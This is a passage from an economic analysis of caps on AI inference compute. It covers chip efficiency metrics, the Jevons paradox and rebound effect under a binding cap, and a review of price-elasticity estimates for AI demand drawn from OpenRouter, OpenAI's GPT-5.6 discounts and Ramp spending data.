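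Multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 uses, makes a similar trade. It stores a compressed version of the keys and values, so the chips have much less data to read during decode. To avoid unpacking the compressed data for every new token, the model does its attention calculations directly on the compressed version. Each attention head then works with lists of 512 numbers instead of the usual 128, so attention during decode takes three to four times as many operations.

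At a context of about 8,500 tokens, Epoch AI's figures imply that latent attention takes roughly as many operations per output token as the parameters do. Ordinary attention would take a third or a quarter as many, so latent attention raises the total for each output token by about 50% to 60%. It could still be worth using under an operations cap, because its smaller cache lets the operator store more sessions and avoid repeating their prefill. For an agent that returns to the same long history hundreds of times, this might well save more operations than latent attention adds.

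### The Inference Performance Index

Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do, because it leaves out memory and the connections between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an alternative that accounts for both, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. The index estimates how much of a fixed set of tasks each type of chip could do, in units of one GB300, a more powerful version of the GB200.

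Nexithon Technologies reports that, on the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work. Its peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's, so it can do about ten times as much agentic work per unit of 8-bit FLOP/s.

Kimi K2.6 shows how memory can produce such a large difference. Its parameters take up 500 of the 640 gigabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H100s, which leaves 140 for the caches of all its users. With 128,000 tokens of context, each cache takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the server has room for about 31 sessions, or roughly four per chip. A GB300 rack has 20,700 gigabytes for its 72 chips and also needs only one copy of the parameters, so it can hold about 4,500 sessions, or more than 60 per chip. That is about 16 times as many per chip, before counting any difference in speed.

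How chips are connected affects their capacity even when the chips are nearly the same. In the index, a GB300 in a 72-chip rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. A larger group can share one copy of the parameters among more users. A capacity cap that counted only peak FLOP/s would therefore allow an operator to almost double its agentic output by connecting its chips differently.

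These figures come from a model of how chips perform, but tests also show a large gap. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, replays recordings of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 did about 20 times as well in this test as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This result is only roughly comparable to Epoch AI's 25-fold estimate because the test mainly measures agents per megawatt rather than per chip.

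Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales data to get the growth figures given earlier, 4.6-fold in a year for agentic inference capacity and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing capacity. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.8, so if total 8-bit FLOP/s had stayed fixed while the mix of chips changed in the same way, the world could have done about 1.8 times as much agentic work.

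Epoch AI's earlier analysis, from May 2026, suggests a smaller effect. Epoch estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It expected inference capacity for a fixed model to grow about as fast as computing capacity, because computing speed would eventually become the bottleneck. New hardware would then add little output under a fixed capacity cap. However, the May estimate assumed that every chip was already in a 72-chip rack, so it left out the one-time gain from replacing older chips in smaller groups. The factor of 1.8 may therefore fall as racks become standard, unless later designs further improve memory and connections.

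Multiplying the 1.8-fold gain by the 3-fold gain from algorithms could overstate the yearly growth in output under a capacity cap, because the 3-fold estimate may already include some of the benefit of better memory and connections. Under an operations cap, most of the 1.8-fold gain would disappear, because faster memory doesn't change the number of operations needed to produce an answer.

### Counting 4-bit and 8-bit operations

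Some chips gain much more speed from shorter numbers than others do. A GB300 does about 5 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and 15 with 4-bit numbers. An H100 does about 2 PFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and has no faster mode for 4-bit ones. The rule for counting FLOP/s therefore determines how many GB300s an operator may install in place of its H100s.

The table below shows what happens when an operator replaces 100 H100s with GB300s under an unchanged cap. The second rule multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits, as US export controls do, and uses whichever format gives the highest result. All three rows use Epoch AI's estimate that a GB300 can do 25 times as much agentic work as an H100.

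| What the cap counts | GB300s allowed in place of 100 H100s | Agentic output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 8-bit numbers | 40 | 10 times |
| Peak speed × number of bits | 27 | 6.7 times |
| Peak speed in the chip's fastest format | 13 | 3.3 times |

Measuring chips by their speed in their fastest number format removes most of the gain, but output still more than triples. Published speeds also depend on the format. NVIDIA's figure of 50 PFLOP/s for Vera Rubin is for 4-bit numbers, while the usual figure of 1 PFLOP/s for an H100 is for 16-bit numbers.

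If a cap on operations counts every operation equally, switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers doesn't reduce the count. If the cap counted bits instead, a 4-bit operation would use half as much of the allowance as an 8-bit one, so a model that worked equally well with 4-bit numbers could produce up to twice as much output under the same cap.

### From FLOP/s to tokens

Aguirre's proposed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s shows how far the theoretical output of a cap can be from what users would receive. A model with 32 billion active parameters needs 64 billion operations per token, leaving out attention. If the chips were always working at their peak, they could process

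10^20 ÷ (6.4 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 billion tokens per second.

But most of these tokens would be input. In Epoch AI's example, the model reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, so only one token in nine is output. That leaves about 170 million output tokens per second.

Attention and idle time reduce the number further. Epoch AI's realistic estimate was 400,000 output tokens per second for a rack with a peak of 720 PFLOP/s. If the cap counts 4-bit operations, it allows about 139 such racks, which together would produce about 56 million output tokens per second, less than 4% of the figure we started with. At 35 tokens per second per user, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest acceptable speed, that is enough for about 1.6 million users at once. If lower demand at night and on weekends cut the average load to half the maximum, average output would be 28 million tokens per second.

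The result changes a great deal with the type of cap and the type of work:

- If the cap counted 8-bit operations, it would allow twice as many of these racks, since a GB200 runs about half as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 4-bit ones. Output would rise to about 111 million tokens per second.
- An operations cap equal to 10^20 FLOP for every second of the day would allow an average of roughly 130 million. Only the operations themselves would count, and the company could install as many extra chips as it needed to make up for idle time.
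- With 128,000 input tokens per request and no caching, output under the original capacity cap would be far lower. Epoch AI's estimate for all the GB200 and GB300 chips in the world falls from 20 billion tokens per second to 500 million when requests become this long. The same 40-fold drop would reduce 56 million to 1.4 million, although caching could recover much of the loss for agents.

A model a tenth the size, with 3.2 billion active parameters, could in theory process about 16 billion tokens per second under the same cap. Actual output might rise less than tenfold, because attention compute usually shrinks less than the number of parameters does. If attention compute fell only fivefold, the model would need about an eighth as many operations per request, and output would rise from 56 million to about 450 million tokens per second. Completed tasks would rise eightfold only if the smaller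 model did the job equally well. If it needed three attempts at each task where the larger model needed one, the cap would allow about 2.7 times as many completed tasks.

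## When does greater efficiency make a fixed cap bind harder?

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons examined a similar problem with coal. British industry depended on it, and Jevons expected the price to rise as miners had to dig deeper. Many people hoped that more efficient engines and furnaces would make up for this. In *The Coal Question*, Jevons called their reasoning "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that greater efficiency would lead Britain to burn more coal.

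Jevons explained that an industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each burns. If blast furnaces need less coal, their owners make larger profits and investors build more furnaces. The price of iron falls, customers buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Where this didn't happen within an industry, Jevons expected that industry's progress to stimulate others that also burned coal.

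Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that few people could afford to run one. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." Between 1769 and 1830, pumping engines became nearly eight times as efficient, and steam power spread through British industry. Scottish ironmakers cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, and their total coal use then rose tenfold, so their output must have grown at least thirtyfold.

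Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of the country's coal. He thought that if families used less, most of the saving would last.

These comparisons don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency. Britain was also building railways, so ironmakers would have sold more iron even at the old price. Jevons himself quotes an account that attributes only part of the iron trade's growth to the hot blast, a more efficient process. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts that in 1936 John Maynard Keynes called the argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated".

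In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes independently revived the idea for energy in general. Harry Saunders named it the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate in 1992 and showed that it holds in standard models of economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Economists now call the underlying mechanism the rebound effect, and Missemer (2012) notes that people remember *The Coal Question* mainly for introducing it.

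Rebound is the part of an expected saving that is lost to greater use. Suppose a factory burns 100 tons of coal a week, and a better engine could do the same work with 50. Power is now cheaper, so the factory does more work and burns 60 tons. It has lost 10 of the 50 tons it expected to save, a rebound of 20%. If it burned 110 tons, the rebound would be 120%. A rebound above 100% is called the Jevons paradox.

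Jevons wrote about a country that could burn as much coal as it was willing to pay for. Under a binding cap, total use cannot rise, so extra demand raises the scarcity price instead.

### How much compute users want

A small model shows when this would happen with AI. Suppose the number of tasks that people want AI to do each day depends on the price per task, *p*:

tasks wanted = A × p^(−ε)

*A* is the number of tasks demanded at a price of $1, and it changes when demand shifts. ε is the price elasticity. If ε is 0.5, cutting the price to a quarter doubles the number of tasks demanded. If ε is 1, the same cut quadruples it.

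Let *e* be output per FLOP, the number of tasks that one operation completes (a tiny fraction), and let *c* be the cost of an operation. A task takes 1/e operations, so it costs c/e. If competition keeps prices close to costs, then p = c/e and

tasks wanted = A × (c/e)^(−ε) = A × c^(−ε) × e^ε

Dividing by *e* gives the number of operations needed for all these tasks:

wanted compute = A × c^(−ε) × e^(ε−1)

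A gain in output per FLOP has two opposite effects in this formula. Each task needs fewer operations, but tasks also become cheaper, so people want more of them. If ε is 0.8, a 1% gain in *e* raises the number of tasks people want by about 0.8%, so demand for compute falls by only about 0.2%. For small gains, the rebound equals the elasticity, here 80%. If ε is above 1, demand for compute rises.

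Cheaper hardware lowers the price of a task without reducing the compute it needs, so it raises wanted compute at any positive elasticity. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a sparse model design that cuts compute per token 18-fold. If quality stayed the same and ε were 0.5, that 18-fold gain in output per FLOP would reduce wanted compute to about a quarter of its original level. An 18-fold fall in the cost of an operation would lower the price of a task by just as much but raise wanted compute more than fourfold.

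### What changes under a cap

Now suppose a government limits AI to *F* operations a day, fewer than users want. AI systems can complete only e × F tasks, so the price rises until people want no more than that. Setting A × p^(−ε) equal to e × F and solving for *p* gives

price per task = (A / (e × F))^(1/ε)

Since one operation completes *e* tasks, users pay *e* times this price for an operation. Subtracting the cost of the operation leaves the scarcity price:

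scarcity price = (A/F)^(1/ε) × e^(1 − 1/ε) − c

If the result is negative, the cap is slack and the scarcity price is zero.

While the cap binds, output always rises in proportion to *e*, whatever the elasticity.

Cheaper hardware always makes the cap bind harder. If the cost of an operation, *c*, falls, the scarcity price rises by the same amount. The price of a task depends on how many tasks the cap allows, not on *c*, so the saving goes to permit holders rather than users.

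Higher output per FLOP (*e*) makes the cap bind harder only if the price elasticity of demand (ε) is greater than 1. Suppose *e* doubles, so the cap allows twice as many tasks. If ε is 2, the price per task has to fall by only 29% for people to buy them all. Each FLOP then completes twice as many tasks at 71% of the old price per task, so it is worth 41% more. If ε is 0.5, the price per task has to fall by 75%, and each FLOP is worth half as much as before.

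The price per task falls only if *e* grows faster than *A*. If both double, the price of a task stays the same and the price of an operation doubles. Jevons's opponents had similarly calculated that if coal became twice as expensive but engines did twice as much work with it, steam power would cost the same. Jevons replied that they had forgotten how efficiency increases consumption. Under a fixed cap, their calculation would be correct if demand had also doubled.

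### A three-year example

Suppose users want exactly as much compute as the cap allows today, and there is no demand shift. Output per FLOP triples every year, in line with the rough estimate for algorithmic progress given earlier. A dollar buys 1.49 times as many operations each year, which is slightly more than the hardware estimates used so far. Without a cap, the price of a task would fall 4.47-fold a year (3 × 1.49), and wanted compute would change each year by a factor of

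4.47^ε / 3

Measured elasticities vary, so the table shows the results for three values after three years.

| Elasticity | Wanted compute, relative to the cap | Tasks completed, compared with today | Fall in the price per task | Scarcity price, relative to the cost of an operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.2 | 27 times | 20-fold | 350% |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 27 times | 68-fold | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 9.5 times | 89-fold | 0 |

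Small differences in elasticity have large effects. At an elasticity of 1.1, users would want more than five times the permitted compute. At 0.5, the cap would allow 27 times as many tasks as today, but users would want only 9.5 times as many, so about two-thirds of the permitted compute would go unused.

Demand for compute stays constant when 4.47^ε equals 3, which gives an elasticity of about 0.73. At any higher elasticity, the cap binds harder every year. The break-even elasticity is below 1 because cheaper hardware increases demand for compute even when higher output per FLOP reduces it. If a dollar bought only 1.3 times as many operations each year, the break-even would be about 0.81.

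Falling profit margins act like cheaper hardware because they also reduce what users pay per operation. If the price of a task fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, while output per FLOP grew only 3-fold, demand for compute would rise at any elasticity above 0.43. This would last only until margins could fall no further.

The case with an elasticity of 0.78 shows that pressure on a cap can rise by one measure and fall by another. In dollars, the scarcity price would peak after about three years, at 9% of what an operation costs today, and then decline. But the cost of an operation would decline faster, so the scarcity price would keep rising as a percentage of that cost. The percentage matters more to somebody thinking of running unlicensed chips, because it is the profit on each dollar spent on computing.

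### How much demand has to shift

The example assumes that demand for AI at an unchanged price never grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, wanted compute falls to about 70% of its previous level each year. The cap would keep binding if better models and new users raised *A*, demand at an unchanged price, by a factor of 1/0.705 a year, or about 42%. If *A* doubled every year, users would want 2.8 times the permitted compute after three years.

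Even then, the price per task would have fallen about 11-fold, because *A* would have grown 8-fold and *e* 27-fold. If *A* quadrupled every year instead, it would outgrow *e*, and the price per task would rise by 78% a year.

Shifts in demand are easy to confuse with responses to lower prices. Fortune (2026) reported that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. One economist it cited explained the rising cost of AI with the Jevons paradox. If both changes had happened over the same period and the price had fallen by exactly 90%, people would be buying 20 times as many tokens. An elasticity of 1.3 could explain that increase without any shift in demand. So could an elasticity of 0.5, which would raise purchases 3.2-fold, combined with a 6.3-fold shift in demand.

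These explanations lead to different predictions. If the elasticity is 1.3, use will keep growing faster than prices fall, even if models stop improving and no new users arrive. If it is 0.5, the pressure on a cap depends on further shifts in demand and will ease if those shifts slow down.

### Costs other than compute

A single elasticity can't hold for every use of AI at every price, partly because compute is only part of what a task costs. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's argument to the use of AI for evaluating work, warns that the analogy "should not be converted into a law". It predicts that organizations will evaluate much more as the cost falls, but only if they have a lot of unmet demand and other costs don't dominate. Use may not rise much if people still have to review the results, if the law limits automation, or if nobody trusts the evaluator.

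Suppose a task takes $50 of compute and $50 of human review, and a 1% fall in the total cost brings 1.6% more tasks. A 1% fall in the price of compute lowers the total cost by only 0.5%, so it brings 0.8% more tasks. The elasticity that matters for the cap is therefore 0.8, which is above the break-even of 0.73. If compute becomes 4.47 times cheaper over a year, the task takes about $11 of compute and still needs $50 of review. Compute is then 18% of the total cost, and the elasticity has dropped to 0.29, far below the break-even.

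Mistakes can have a similar effect. *The Headless Firm* (2026) defines the marginal cost of a task done by an AI agent as

cost of a task = compute cost + expected cost of errors

The expected cost of errors depends on how likely the agent is to make a mistake and how much the mistake would cost. *The Headless Firm* argues that for valuable work, such as executing contracts or settling payments, this expected cost is far larger than the cost of compute and sets a permanent minimum on the cost of a task. If so, cheaper chips would do little to increase the number of such tasks.

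But costly mistakes also give users a reason to buy more compute for each task. Suppose an agent handles a $10,000 payment with a 1% chance of losing it all, an expected loss of $100. A second check that halves the risk is worth $50, so it makes sense to buy it at $5 but not at $60. *The Headless Firm* itself predicts that cheaper tokens will increase demand for longer reasoning, partly because models can use the extra compute to verify their work. Expensive errors could therefore limit the number of tasks and still raise the compute used for each one.

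### Saturation

Jevons's exception for household fires suggests another limit. A house needs only so much heat, and some uses of AI may be similar. Someone with five emails to translate won't translate fifty when the price falls. Demand for such uses should become less elastic as they become cheap.

Demand as a whole need not become less elastic. Suppose half of today's wanted compute goes to simple uses with an elasticity of 0.3, and the other half to open-ended work with an elasticity of 1.2. The average is 0.75, and with the growth rates in the three-year example, a constant elasticity of 0.75 would raise wanted compute by about 8% in three years. But if each half kept its own elasticity, compute for simple uses would fall to 14% of its original level, while compute for open-ended work would grow about eightfold. The total would be about 4.1 times its original level, nearly all of it for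 open-ended work.

So today's average elasticity can be a poor guide to the future, even if no single use becomes more elastic. Whether greater efficiency makes the cap bind harder depends on how large the most elastic uses are and whether they reach a limit of their own.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) provides some evidence that users switch to newer models faster for programming than for translation. The paper studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where application developers buy access to models from many companies. Programming accounted for about half of the tokens that OpenRouter sorted by use, and translation for less than 1%. In programming, a leading model lost half of its share of tokens in about nine weeks. In translation, a leading model's share did not fall during its first year. Models more than a year old still handled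 12% of translation tokens in 2026, but only 0.2% of programming tokens.

This suggests that many people who use AI for translation are satisfied with the models they have, while programmers want better ones. It doesn't show that the amount of translation has stopped growing. Zhang and colleagues think new customers were still adopting the models for translation during most of that year, which would hide some of the decline. Simple uses may also be more common than they are in OpenRouter's data, which leave out AI companies' own consumer products and large companies with negotiated contracts.

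### Better models

The model also assumes that people keep wanting tasks of the same quality. On OpenRouter, users have spent most of the efficiency gains on better AI models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a token fell by 71% a year between early 2024 and October 2026, holding constant the AI model's capability, speed and some other features. The average price users paid fell by only 17% a year over the same period.

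Better models often need more compute per answer. Suppose output per FLOP at a fixed quality triples in a year, and users move to a better model that takes 2.5 times as many operations per answer as the old one now does. A binding cap then allows only 1.2 times as many answers as before, although each one is better.

To include this in the formula, we can count each of the new answers as 2.5 standard tasks, so that moving to better models increases demand. This increase is a response to price if users could not afford the better model before, and a demand shift if the better model did not exist, though it is often both.

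### Redesigning products around cheap inference

Companies can also respond to lower prices by building products that use more AI. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, called this a "structural Jevons paradox" and argued that falling inference prices lead companies to adopt agents that use more compute, which makes total demand for compute "super-elastic". That was the first version of the paper, which was later retitled *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. The December 2026 version no longer uses "structural Jevons paradox" in its title or abstract, but it still describes the mechanism in an appendix.

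In that version, a company chooses the complexity of its product, *d*, which stands for things like the depth of reasoning and the number of times an agent uses a tool. Its profit is proportional to

(1 + φ × d^ν) × (P − p × (1 + ξ × d))^(1/ψ)

*P* is the price of the company's product, and *p* is now the price of a token. The first bracket is the benefit of complexity. Since ν is between 0 and 1, each further increase in complexity helps less than the one before. The second bracket is what remains of the product's price after paying for tokens. The parameter φ sets the size of the benefit, ξ sets the extra token use, and ψ describes how much production depends on AI rather than labor. When tokens become cheaper, the company can afford more complexity before the cost outweighs the benefit.

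A numerical example shows how strong this effect can be. If φ and ξ are 1, ν and ψ are 0.5, and the token price is a tenth of the product's price, the best choice of *d* is 1, and the company uses 2 tokens (in arbitrary units) for each product it makes. If the token price halves, the best choice of *d* rises to about 2.5, and each product takes about 3.5 tokens. The company also produces a third more, so its total token use rises 2.35-fold, an elasticity of about 1.2. If it had kept its old design, its token use would have risen by only an eighth, an elasticity of less than 0.2.

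Companies need time to redesign their products, so an elasticity measured soon after a price change may be too low to use in analyzing a cap that will last for years, as these illustrative numbers show.

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how price affects the number of tokens per request, but could not establish even the direction of the effect. They compared models with different prices, and their estimates ranged from −0.12 to +0.19, depending on the statistical method. People give more complicated work to more capable models, which hides any effect of price. In the rest of their analysis, they set the effect to zero.

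The overall trend fits the theory. The average request from coding agents on OpenRouter grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price at a given level of quality fell. But the models also improved during those months, so developers may have given them longer jobs because the models could now complete them. A binding cap would slow the growth in request size if price was the main reason for it, because the cap would keep compute expensive. If better models were the main reason, demand would keep rising at any given price, and the cap would bind harder even at a low elasticity.

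## How strongly does demand respond to lower prices?

Nobody has measured the price elasticity of demand for AI as a whole, which anyone setting a worldwide inference cap would need to know. Researchers have instead estimated how many tokens a particular model or seller gains when it charges less than others. Their elasticity estimates range from about 0.05 to just above 1, and a discount OpenAI offered in summer 2026 implies figures as high as 1.9. Most of this evidence comes from OpenRouter, where developers can switch models by changing one name in their code.

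### Comparing sellers of the same model

The simplest method is to plot each model's price against its use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2026) did this with OpenRouter's data and found an almost flat line. A model that cost 10% less was used only about 0.5% to 0.7% more, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07.

That comparison mixes price with quality. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 37 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, but customers bought thousands of times as many tokens of it because it was far more capable. The flat line doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had changed its price, and Aubakirova and colleagues don't claim that it shows cause. They expect price to matter more as models become equally good. Customers would then switch between models more readily, but they might not use more AI in total.

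Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, got around the problem by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model. They used 32,539 observations from 2025, each giving one seller's tokens for one model on one day, and fitted an equation of this form:

log(tokens) = −ε × log(price) + (effects of speed, delay and context length) + (adjustments)

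The estimate relies heavily on two sets of adjustments. One, for each model on each day, removes anything that affects all of the model's sellers at once, such as good publicity. The other, for each seller of each model, removes lasting differences between sellers, such as a better reputation. The estimate then shows whether a seller sells more tokens when it becomes cheaper relative to its competitors.

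The elasticity was 0.55 without adjusting for the model, 1.08 after adjusting for it, and 1.11 with the full set of adjustments (standard error 0.22; 95% confidence interval about 0.7 to 1.5). Some of the response is automatic, because many customers let OpenRouter's software choose the seller, which it does taking price into account.

An elasticity of 1.11 for one seller implies a smaller elasticity for the whole market. Suppose a seller handles 100 million tokens a day, cuts its price by 1% and gains 1.11 million tokens. If 900,000 of those come from competitors, only 210,000 are new. If every seller cut its price by 1%, they could not all take customers from one another, so each would gain only the new tokens and the market's elasticity would be 0.21.

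The split between new and diverted tokens in this example is invented, since Demirer and colleagues did not measure it. They argue only that the elasticity for all AI use must be substantially smaller than their estimate. Because their estimate is already close to 1, they conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run.

### Estimates for models and product lines

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a thesis at New York University's Stern School of Business, Lisk (2026) tried to estimate how customers choose between models. The posted prices of individual models hardly changed during the 27 weeks of data, so Lisk combined the models into 20 groups, such as all of one company's flagship models. The average price paid within a group changes more often, but partly because customers switch to a cheaper model in the same group. Demand can therefore affect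 the average price as well as respond to it. Lisk tried to correct for this with measures of how much competition each group faced.

The resulting elasticity is 0.78, but it depends heavily on the assumed number of potential customers not using these products. Lisk assumed that OpenRouter handled half of the potential market. Assuming two-thirds raises the elasticity to 1.10. This estimate is weaker evidence than the comparison between sellers of identical models.

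Zhang and colleagues compared 261 paid versions of models, adjusting for capability, speed and other features, and found an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version. DeepSeek's very cheap releases of early 2025 did not provide the natural experiment they had hoped for, because competitors barely changed their posted prices in response and the same calculation gave similar results for other eight-week periods. The 0.7 figure therefore describes differences between models, and it is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at price changes for the same version, they found an elasticity of 0.36, with a margin of error that includes zero.

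There is an economic reason to think that 0.7 is too low for a single model. At that elasticity, a company that raised its price by 10% would sell only about 6% fewer tokens. It would earn more revenue and spend less on computing, so it should keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive to it. Zhang and colleagues' model of profitable pricing likewise requires an elasticity above 1.

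A more serious limitation for studying a cap is that these methods all miss any response common to the whole market. Demirer and colleagues remove each model's daily total, Lisk removes changes that affect the whole market in a given week, and Zhang and colleagues measure each version's share of OpenRouter's tokens. If every seller halved its price and every customer then used twice as many tokens, the shares would stay the same and the equations would show no response.

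Lisk's equation implies that if all prices fell by 1%, total use across the whole market would rise by about 0.1%. This figure depends on Lisk's assumption that half of the potential market is elsewhere, because it is the estimated effect of price (0.211) multiplied by that half. No general price fall in the data supports the result.

### OpenAI's discounts in July and August 2026

OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026: Sol (the most capable), Terra (mid-priced), and Luna (the cheapest). OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes what happened when OpenAI offered Terra and Luna at half price through OpenRouter's marketplace from July 27 to August 14.

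OpenAI also cut its own list prices during the offer. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced on July 30 that Luna would cost 80% less and Terra 20% less, with no change for Sol, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported the cuts the same day. The cuts and the half-price offer together made Luna 90% cheaper and Terra 60% cheaper than at launch. The price of a million input tokens on Luna fell from $1 to 10 cents.

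OpenRouter compared average daily use during the offer with average daily use from July 8 to July 26. The implied elasticity is the logarithm of the factor by which token use grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the price fell. For Terra, that is ln(5.6) ÷ ln(2.5), or about 1.9.

| Model | Largest price cut | Daily tokens, compared with before | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
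| Terra | 60% | 5.6 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8 times | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1 times | – |

The full price cuts did not apply for the first three days. Allowing for this raises the elasticities to about 2.0 for Terra and 1.3 for Luna. They fall by about 0.1 if we assume that demand for both models would otherwise have grown as much as demand for Sol.

A bigger problem is that the comparison period was also the launch period. Developers need time to test a new model and build it into their products, so use of Terra and Luna would probably have grown even at the original prices. Use of Sol hardly grew, which suggests that this effect was small, but developers may adopt a flagship model faster than cheaper ones.

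Usage after the half-price offer suggests that something besides price affected demand. When the offer ended, the lower list prices remained, so Terra and Luna cost twice as much as they had the day before. Yet over the next six days, customers used 38% more tokens per day on the two models than during the offer. Some developers had presumably finished testing the models and started using them in their products.

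More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the offer. In the six days afterward, about 32% of them used either model, and 18% used them at least as much as before. OpenRouter attributed the higher total mostly to "a few whales", or very large customers. A temporary discount can therefore raise demand after it ends by persuading a few companies to adopt a model, even if most customers leave. Six days is too short to show how long the effect lasted.

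### New use or customers from rivals?

The elasticities of 1.1 and 1.9 are for two models whose competitors did not offer the same discount. Customers who used a similar model from another company could save money by switching to these models without using AI more. If prices fell across the market, they would have much less reason to switch.

OpenRouter reports that Terra and Luna rose from 0.7% to 7.8% of all its tokens, and that about three-quarters of this gain came from other companies. This doesn't show that customers switched, because a company can lose share without losing any customers. Suppose OpenRouter handled 100 tokens before the offer, of which 92.9 went to OpenAI's competitors. If the discount had brought in 7.7 new tokens for Terra and Luna and nobody had switched, the competitors would have had 92.9 tokens out of 107.7. Their share would have fallen by 6.6 percentage points,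 which is more than the 5.3 points it actually fell.

Use of most other companies' models rose slightly in absolute terms, although use of Anthropic's fell. Use of some might have grown faster without OpenAI's discount, so the figures are compatible with a lot of switching or very little.

OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while its share of OpenRouter's total rose from 7.1% to 12.4%, so the total must have grown by only about a tenth. Some of that growth may not have been new use of AI. The half-price offer applied to purchases through OpenRouter, so developers who normally bought tokens directly from OpenAI had a reason to move their work there for three weeks.

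### Spending by American businesses

Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, tracks AI use beyond OpenRouter. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price businesses paid for a million tokens fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. Token use would have had to rise by 69% for spending to stay the same. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, wrote that token use was growing but perhaps not by enough to offset the lower prices.

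If so, the elasticity was below 1 even if all of the growth was a response to price. Better models and new users probably caused some of the growth, so the true elasticity was probably even lower.

However, the price figure reflects more than price cuts. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Kharazian attributes the decline partly to lower list prices and partly to customers choosing cheaper models. Some businesses had set a mid-priced model as the default for all employees. A company that does this pays less per token even if list prices stay the same, and it may make the change because it wants to spend less on AI.

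At the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI, monthly AI spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. One month of data from a small group is weak evidence, especially in August, when many engineers are on vacation. Ramp had also just raised its July estimate from about $7,400 to $7,976. Using the earlier estimate, the decline would have been less than 3%.

These numbers are also harder to apply to a cap because some customers switch to cheaper models. The elasticity in the cap model refers to tasks of a fixed quality, while OpenRouter and Ramp count tokens. If a company switches to a model a quarter the size and uses twice as many tokens, its compute use falls by about half.

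### Weeks and years

Demirer and colleagues estimate the response of demand from day-to-day price differences. They warn that this could miss the slower response of companies that redesign their products around cheap AI.

Even switching between models takes time. In the model that Zhang and colleagues use, only some customers reconsider their choice in any given week. If *ρ* is the share who do not, the part of the full response that has occurred *k* weeks after a price change is

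1 − ρ^(k+1)

Suppose one customer in ten reconsiders each week, so *ρ* is 0.9. After four weeks, only 41% of the response has happened. If the full elasticity is 1.1, a researcher would measure about 0.45 at that point. After a year, nearly all of the switching is complete, but companies may still be finding new uses.

Larger companies may be slower to respond to lower prices than OpenRouter's customers. Demirer and colleagues also had data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, where about half of the firms used only one model in a given month and most of the others did more than 90% of their work with a single model. Zhang and colleagues consider OpenRouter's customers the most price-sensitive part of the market, so short-run estimates based on them could overstate how much other customers respond to prices.

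Existing customers can expand their use a great deal within a year. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites OpenAI data showing that output tokens grew about fourfold by March 2026 among firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025. Peterson argues that this growth depends on customers connecting models to their own systems and reorganizing work around them. Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who help customers do this.

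The fourfold increase can't be converted into an elasticity because the firms bought subscriptions rather than paying per token, and because the models improved during those nine months. But the increase shows that use can keep growing long after a company first adopts AI, which a study of daily or weekly price changes would miss.

New models offer some evidence that some uses become worthwhile only at a low price. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its use grew almost exactly as fast as use of its predecessor fell, so it mostly replaced the older model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was less capable but fast and cheap. Demirer and colleagues found that it seemed to add to total use without taking much from other leading models. They had no comparison group, so other events may explain part of the difference.

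Some theorists assume that demand for inference is highly elastic. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts an elasticity above 1 because lower prices make more applications worth running. The argument is plausible, especially over several years, but it is not a measurement.

### Lighting and energy

Older technologies have much longer records. Fouquet and Pearson (2012), in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, studied about 300 years of lighting in the United Kingdom, during which gas and then electricity replaced candles and oil lamps. They estimated demand for light rather than for fuel, which is a good parallel to measuring demand for completed AI tasks rather than for compute.

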